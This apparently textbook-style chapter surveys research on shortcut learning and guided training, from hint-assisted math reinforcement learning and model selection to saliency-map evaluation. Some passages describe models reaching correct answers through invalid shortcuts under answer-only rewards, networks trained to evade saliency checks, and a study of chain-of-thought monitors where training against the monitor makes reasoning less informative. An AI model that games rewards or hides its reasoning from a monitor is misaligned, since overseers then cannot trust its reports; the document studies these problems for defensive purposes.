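The smaller model never receives a hinted prompt, so the question is whether it can learn to produce something equally useful without the tutor. Compared with training on the reasoning model's unedited solutions, SPLICE raised accuracy on AIME, a competition for American school students, from 60.6% to 64.4% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.0 to 6.9 points). On olympiad problems that require a proof, the average score rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7, and attempts scoring at least 6 rose from 20 to 41 out of 1,440. Training only on solutions the reasoning model had completed correctly by itself gave 59.9% on AIME and 1.04 on proofs.

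The model trained with hints wrote passages resembling the tutor's hints in 30.5% of its proof attempts, even with no tutor present. Models trained without hints never did. The wording of these passages was highly predictable, but the text after them was less predictable than usual, as if the model was then trying something new. The passages don't contain the tutor's knowledge of the solution. Attempts that included them scored about half a point higher overall, but only 0.16 higher when Mahdavi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, so the passages may not be the cause of the higher scores.

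Too much help during training also had a lasting effect on the model. Of the 2,130 accepted solutions, 238 contained hints at the strongest level that had led to no verified progress. The researchers first removed solutions with other defects, which left 219 of the 238. Excluding those 219 as well increased the number of proof attempts that the trained model finished without intervention from 820 to 927. The model had apparently been learning from them to repeat itself when stuck.

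### What a correct answer leaves open

The reward doesn't specify how a model should solve a problem, even when it solves it without a hint. On the trapezoid problem, the model might apply the law of cosines twice in one solution. In another, it might read "just above 25" in the hint, assume that a competition answer is a whole number, and write 25 after a few lines of irrelevant algebra. Both solutions receive a reward of 1, and GRPO makes every token in both more likely.

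Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training checks only the final answer, so the reasoning before it may still contain invented claims. A hint can make this problem worse by giving the model a new way to reach the right answer without a valid argument. Their experiment with the answer in the prompt is the extreme case, and the shortcut was easy to detect because accuracy collapsed when the answer was removed. A habit of guessing whole numbers would be harder to detect because it also works on some problems without hints.

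Hint reliance doesn't measure whether reasoning is sound. If a flawed argument reaches the right answer and is equally likely with and without the hint, its reliance is zero and HiLL treats it as fully transferable, while a valid argument that the model would never have found without the hint has high reliance. Researchers can plant a hint and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions using it, but GRPO with answer checking doesn't reward the model for doing so.

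The solution to a proof problem is an argument, so grading it means grading part of the reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the scores of three automatic judges, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs. The judges read only the final write-up, not the reasoning that led to it. Using such scores as a reward would specify more of the intended behaviour than checking a numerical answer does, but it would also train the model on the judges' mistakes.

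## How can guidance be checked without a complete test of the target?

In guided training, developers must choose at least the guidance weight $\lambda$ and when to stop. Held-out data that contain the shortcut are a poor basis for either choice, because models that use it score better on them. Data in which the shortcut fails would be better, but developers cannot deliberately collect and label such data without knowing what the shortcut is, and guidance is meant to help when they don't know.

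### What different kinds of data can settle

The two-feature model shows how badly ordinary held-out data can mislead. Suppose all the marks are correct, the shortcut equals the label exactly, and the intended feature has noise of variance $\nu$. The expected loss on ordinary data is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \nu w_1^2,$$

which is lowest at $(0, 1)$, where the model uses only the shortcut. Training without guidance leads to that point, so a developer who tunes $\lambda$ on ordinary data will choose $\lambda = 0$ however good the marks are. Without the noise, every value of $\lambda$ gives a loss of zero, and the data provide no basis for a choice.

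Teney and colleagues found a similar problem in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images to be classified as tumour or normal, with training, validation and test images from different hospitals. They trained many classifiers and recorded their accuracy after every pass through the data. Accuracy on new images from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the validation or test hospitals. The best model for the validation hospitals was usually not the best for the test hospitals, so labels from one unfamiliar hospital may be of little help in choosing a model for another.

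Labels from the place where people will use the model are much more informative. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospitals' images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test images. This is partly because the models differed widely. With 900 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a sample of this size is large enough to identify a bad model but not to reliably separate two good ones.

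The criterion for choosing a training method's settings can matter as much as the method itself. Lee and colleagues compared their method, DivDis, with three earlier methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) when developers choose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires a label for the shortcut, and when they choose them by average accuracy. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

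| Dataset and rule for choosing the settings | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, by worst group | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds, by average | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, by worst group | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
| CelebA, by average | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when only the rule for choosing its settings changed. A published gain from guidance therefore means little unless we know which data the researchers used to choose $\lambda$.

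Developers can still make some choices honestly with limited data, as long as they don't expect the data to answer more than they can.

| Data | What developers can choose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data like the training data | A $\lambda$ that keeps task accuracy acceptable, and a stopping point after both losses level off | Whether the guidance points to the right feature |
| Unlabelled data from the place of use | Which models behave differently enough to be worth comparing | Which of them is right |
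| A few labels from the place of use | One of those models | Rare cases, and errors that all the models share |
| Labels for a known shortcut as well | The model with the best worst-group accuracy | Any other shortcut |

Labels used to choose a model can't also give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, so developers need a second set for that. They should also ask whether the first set would be more useful for training. A fair comparison trains the unguided model on the labels that were used to choose $\lambda$ for the guided model.

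### Training classifiers to disagree

DivDis makes the ambiguity visible by training several classifiers that fit the same labels in different ways. They share most of one network, and each has its own output layer, or *head*. Training uses the labelled images and a set of unlabelled images from the place of use. For heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with predictions $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_N$, the loss is

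$$\sum_i L_{\text{task}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. The third compares the frequency of each label in a head's predictions with an expected frequency $p(y)$, so that a head can't make the second term zero by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

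Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the background and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. Both would then depend on the same feature. Their mutual information would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two balanced classes, so the loss discourages this solution by penalising mutual information. If half of the unlabelled birds are on the wrong background, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background have a mutual information of zero.

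The second stage needs a few labels. A person labels the images on which the heads' predictions differ most, and the method selects the head with the most correct predictions on those images.

On Waterbirds without the exceptions, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels. Two separately trained networks together reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. With four labels, DivDis still did better than two methods that trained on 128 labelled images from the shifted data. On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4% at an unfamiliar hospital, while the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

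Choosing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ was easier than choosing the settings of the other methods. Across the values that Lee and colleagues tried on Waterbirds, ordinary accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy. A likely reason is that pushing the heads too hard towards independence stops them from fitting the training labels, which would also lower accuracy on ordinary data.

The method's weakness is that it depends on the unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues took theirs from the balanced validation set, where the shortcut fails half the time. If bird and background agreed in every unlabelled image, two accurate heads would make identical predictions, and the loss could separate them only by making one less accurate. If 5% of the images broke the correlation, a perfect bird head and a perfect background head would still have a mutual information of about 0.49, so the loss would push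 the heads away from the solutions the developers want to compare. DivDis also did poorly on CelebA, scoring 55.0% compared with 81.1% for JTT, which used labels for the shortcut.

### How many labels decide between two models?

Suppose classifiers A and B each label 1,000 unlabelled photographs and disagree on 400. With two classes, exactly one of them is right about each of the 400. Let $d$ be the share of photographs on which they disagree and $a$ the share of those on which A is right. The difference in accuracy is then

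$$\text{accuracy of A} - \text{accuracy of B} = d(2a - 1).$$

Labelling any of the other 600 photographs can't change this difference. If A is right about 360 of the 400, then $a = 0.9$ and A is 32 points more accurate. A developer who labels one randomly chosen disagreement has a 90% chance of identifying A as the better model. Taking the majority of three labels raises that chance to 97%, and the majority of five raises it to 99%. A developer who labelled photographs chosen at random from all 1,000 would need 12.5 labels on average to get five for disagreements.

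Now suppose the models disagree on only 50 photographs and A is right about 30 of them. Labelling all 50 shows that A is one point more accurate on these 1,000 photographs. This is weak evidence that A is better in general, since 50 flips of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five. But the choice matters less, because two models that disagree on 5% of photographs can't differ by more than five points in accuracy.

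DivDis selects the photographs with the largest disagreement for labelling, rather than a random sample. These may all be of one kind, such as ducks on grass, so the result can misrepresent the other disagreements. Sampling at random from the 400 avoids this and requires only a few more labels.

Neither approach examines the 600 photographs on which the models agree, and both models may be wrong about some of them. If both use colour, for example, they might mislabel every brown waterbird. Checking a random 60 of the 600 is therefore sensible. If the models labelled all 60 correctly, we can be 95% confident that their error rate among the 600 is below 5%.

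Developers can choose $\lambda$ or a stopping point in the same way. They can run the models trained with $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$ on unlabelled data and label only the examples where the predictions differ. If the predictions hardly differ, developers don't need to choose carefully between the models.

### Two other ways to find alternatives

Teney and colleagues also train several models together, but make them differ in their input gradients. For each pair of models, they penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

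This works neatly in the two-feature model. Take two models with weights $(w, 1-w)$ and $(v, 1-v)$, both of which fit the training labels. Their gradients are perpendicular when $wv + (1-w)(1-v) = 0$. When the shortcut reverses, their outputs for an example with $y = +1$ are $2w - 1$ and $2v - 1$, and the condition implies

$$(2w-1)(2v-1) = -1.$$

One output is therefore positive and the other negative, so the models disagree on every reversed example, and one label is enough to choose between them. This holds for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and for less obvious pairs such as $(2,-1)$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$.

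Two image models can easily have perpendicular gradients and still make the same predictions on every realistic photograph, for example by using different single pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn these directions from unlabelled images.

They tested this on collages of four small pictures, all of which predicted the label in training. In each of four test sets, only one picture still predicted it. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when that picture was the handwritten digit, and 50.0% when it was the house number or the vehicle. The new method, with eight models, further training and some merging of the best ones, averaged 85.4% over the four test sets, almost the same as training on the test conditions directly (85.5%). Perpendicular gradients alone gave 71.9%, even with 1,024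 models.

Achieving these scores requires already knowing which model is best for each test set. The same applies to Camelyon17, where the best of about a dozen models scored 82.5% at the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% after ordinary training. The method produces good candidates, but developers still need labels or expert judgement to choose one.

Ross and colleagues search for alternative rules one at a time, without unlabelled data. They train a network, mark every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one for that example, and train a new network with a penalty for using the marked features. They then add the new network's most important features to the marked set and repeat. On their small coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. An expert can compare the networks' saliency maps and choose between them.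 But if two rules depend on the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a bird, marking those pixels penalises both rules, and the search may miss one of them.

### Planting a shortcut

Choosing a model by its saliency map only makes sense if the map shows what the model uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, test this by planting a shortcut whose location they know. They copy some texts from a dataset, insert new marker words at random positions and let the markers determine the label, whatever the text says. The additional examples enlarge the dataset by 20%. They use three types of shortcut:

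- a single marker word gives the label;
- a marker gives the label only if a second special word is also present;
- two markers give the label through their order.

Before judging any saliency map, they check that the model learned the shortcut. It has to score almost 100% on texts where only the markers predict the label, while a model trained on the original data has to score 50%. The models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7% on every one of these tests, and their accuracy on normal texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. They then measure a map's *precision*, which is the share of marker words among its highest-rated words, using the top word for the first type of shortcut and the top two for the others.

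The table shows precision on short film reviews for an LSTM (an older network that reads a text word by word) and for BERT. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which researchers have to reduce to one score. LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

| Saliency method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: two words | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: two words | BERT: order |
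|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the list | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 hidden versions | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient times input found the single marker every time in the LSTM and 29% of the time in BERT. The way a word's gradient was reduced to a single number also mattered. A gradient of $(3, -3)$ has a length of 4.2 but an average of zero, so averaging can hide a word that strongly affects the output. Results also differed between tasks for the same network. The length of the gradient found the LSTM's single marker in 95% of film reviews but only 37% of comments in a toxic-language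 dataset. Each figure comes from one trained model, so small differences may be due to chance.

Developers should therefore plant a shortcut in their own data and train on it with the guidance they intend to use. They should check the result with a different saliency method from the one in the guidance loss, because guidance improves the map it penalises more than it improves other maps. They can also use the planted shortcut to choose $\lambda$, by randomising it in held-out data and finding the values at which the model stops depending on it. This doesn't require knowing the real shortcut, but it helps only if the real one resembles the planted one. Values of $\lambda$ that stop the model from relying on a marker in the corner may not stop it from relying on a tint that covers the whole image.

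### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers who plant a shortcut know where to look for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations also help people who don't know what the shortcut is. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as dependent on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if this figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

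The next table gives results for the tag in hand X-rays. The network's task was to estimate the stage of bone development from these X-rays. The scores measure visual similarity, with 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that passes only positive signals backwards.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
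|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network's map of a tagged image, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, compared with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and normal networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The gradient map highlighted the tag almost as much in the network that ignored it as in the network that depended on it, so a bright tag on a saliency map is only weak evidence of a shortcut. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

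The last row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer to the problem. The numbers support this less clearly. The paper treats scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two networks did differ. But two normal networks may differ just as much, and a developer usually has no normal network for comparison.

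The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that depended on a planted signal, the median was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation when participants had no warning about shortcuts. Explanations made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as the striped pattern, affects the prediction.

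Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of the training images. They measure how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights, then compute the gradient of that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. They report finding small patches that served as shortcuts and that conventional maps missed.

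Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for links between the features that represent concepts inside vision transformers. They tested these links by removing the ten concepts most strongly connected to a class. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, but did not fall when they removed random concepts instead. They also use the links to search for shortcuts automatically, without knowledge of the task. Such a search may find a link between "water" and "waterbird", but someone who knows the target still has to decide whether it is a shortcut.

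### Penalising the features that the task needs

Quintin Pope proposes testing a saliency method by training a network in a way that rewards evading it. Developers mark every feature that could help solve the task, then penalise the network for depending on any of them, increasing the penalty until the saliency map gives these features almost no importance. If the network is still accurate, it must be using the marked features in a way the saliency method doesn't detect. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a more robust method.

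A small example shows how evasion could work. Let $x_1$ be the only informative feature, equal to the label $+1$ or $-1$, and let $u$ be a second feature that is always 1. The function

$$f(x_1, u) = x_1 u^{99}$$

equals $x_1$ on all the data, so it gets every label right. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute 1% of the output to $x_1$ and 99% to $u$, although $u$ never varies and contains no information about the label. Under Pope's test, accuracy would stay at 100% while the importance of the marked feature almost vanished. The cubic function in the two-feature example evades a plain gradient in a similar way.

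Pope proposed the test but reported no results. The closest experiment here is the third round of Ross and colleagues' search, in which the penalty covered both rules that could solve the task. The network then did no better than guessing, so it had apparently found no way around the gradient penalty. But Ross and colleagues warn that the accuracy figure may be misleading because the guidance weight in that round was $10^6$, a thousand times the usual value. A penalty that strong may stop a network from learning anything.

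Developers could separate the two explanations with a control that applies the same penalty to features the task doesn't need. If accuracy also collapses, the penalty is interfering with training in general. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the collapse in the main test is evidence that the saliency method is hard to evade.

For photographs, the hardest part is marking every useful feature. If the annotators mark the bird but not the water, the network can stay accurate by using the water, and the saliency method will look worse than it is. Using images in which a planted feature is the only evidence for the label would avoid this problem. Even then, the test shows only whether training produced a network that evades the method under the conditions the developers tried.

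### Cues in a language model's prompt

A language model trained with hints may rely too much on suggestions in its prompt. Testing it without hints shows whether it needs them, but not how it responds to misleading ones. Developers can test this by asking the same question with and without a cue that suggests a particular answer, then measuring how often the answer follows the cue and how often the model's written reasoning mentions it.

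Suppose a cue suggests a wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions. The model gives that answer to 50 of them without the cue and to 250 with it, including the same 50. The cue has therefore changed 200 of the 950 answers it could have changed, or 21%, which measures the model's dependence on the cue. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 80 of those 200 cases, it discloses the cue's influence 40% of the time. Training could improve either percentage without improving the other.

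In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026), a second language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether a cue affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it does not flag. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, and getting 80% right in both groups scores 0.64. The researchers include a test only if the cue changes at least 5% of the answers, because otherwise there is too little to detect.

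They tracked this score while training two small models with rewards for correct answers and the required format. The table shows the highest average score each model reached with different training data. Instruction-following tasks require the model to meet explicit conditions in the prompt.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
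| The same plus instruction following | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Instruction following in a second stage | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may explain part of their advantage. In all conditions, most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Xiong and colleagues report that two studies from 2025 also found early gains that later levelled off or reversed. Training on mathematics alone raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score never went higher. Better performance on the tasks did not reliably come with a higher score.

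The results don't show that answers came to depend more on the written reasoning. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt. A model may therefore mention a cue more often because it pays more attention to the whole prompt, while its answer still depends on computation the text doesn't describe.

Planted cues reveal only the kinds of influence developers thought to plant. The score also depends on how well the monitor reads the model's reasoning, and it was lower on harder tasks. Developers should not use the score as a reward. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which training against a monitor made the reasoning less informative, because the model learned to satisfy the monitor.

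### An order for the checks

These methods complement each other if developers use them in a sensible order. The early steps need few labels from the setting where the model will be used, and each step can rule out models before the more demanding steps.

1. Describe the intended behaviour and list every suspected shortcut. Collect unlabelled data from the place of use, and set aside a random sample for the final test.
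2. Plant shortcuts of several kinds in a copy of the training data, including at least one inside the rationale. Check that an unguided model learns them, then find a saliency method that detects them and a range of $\lambda$ that removes them.
3. Train on the real data with several values of $\lambda$ in that range, together with control guidance. Discard models that lose too much ordinary accuracy or don't follow the guidance on new examples.
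4. Train alternative models that fit equally well. Compare all the remaining candidates on the unlabelled data, label a random selection of the disagreements and a smaller selection of the agreements, and choose a model.
5. Change the suspected shortcuts directly. For images, test the object alone and the shortcut alone. For language models, test without the hint and with misleading cues.
6. Label the sample from the first step and test the chosen model on it once. If the result leads to further changes in the model, use a new sample for the next final test.

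A model can pass all six steps and still depend on a shortcut. If it makes no errors on 300 random test images, its error rate in that setting is probably below 1%, but a shortcut that fails on one image in 1,000 has a 74% chance of working on all 300. The hospital may also buy a new scanner next year that produces images unlike any in the sample. And if every candidate model shares a shortcut that holds throughout the unlabelled data, neither comparing their predictions nor labelling more of that data will reveal it.
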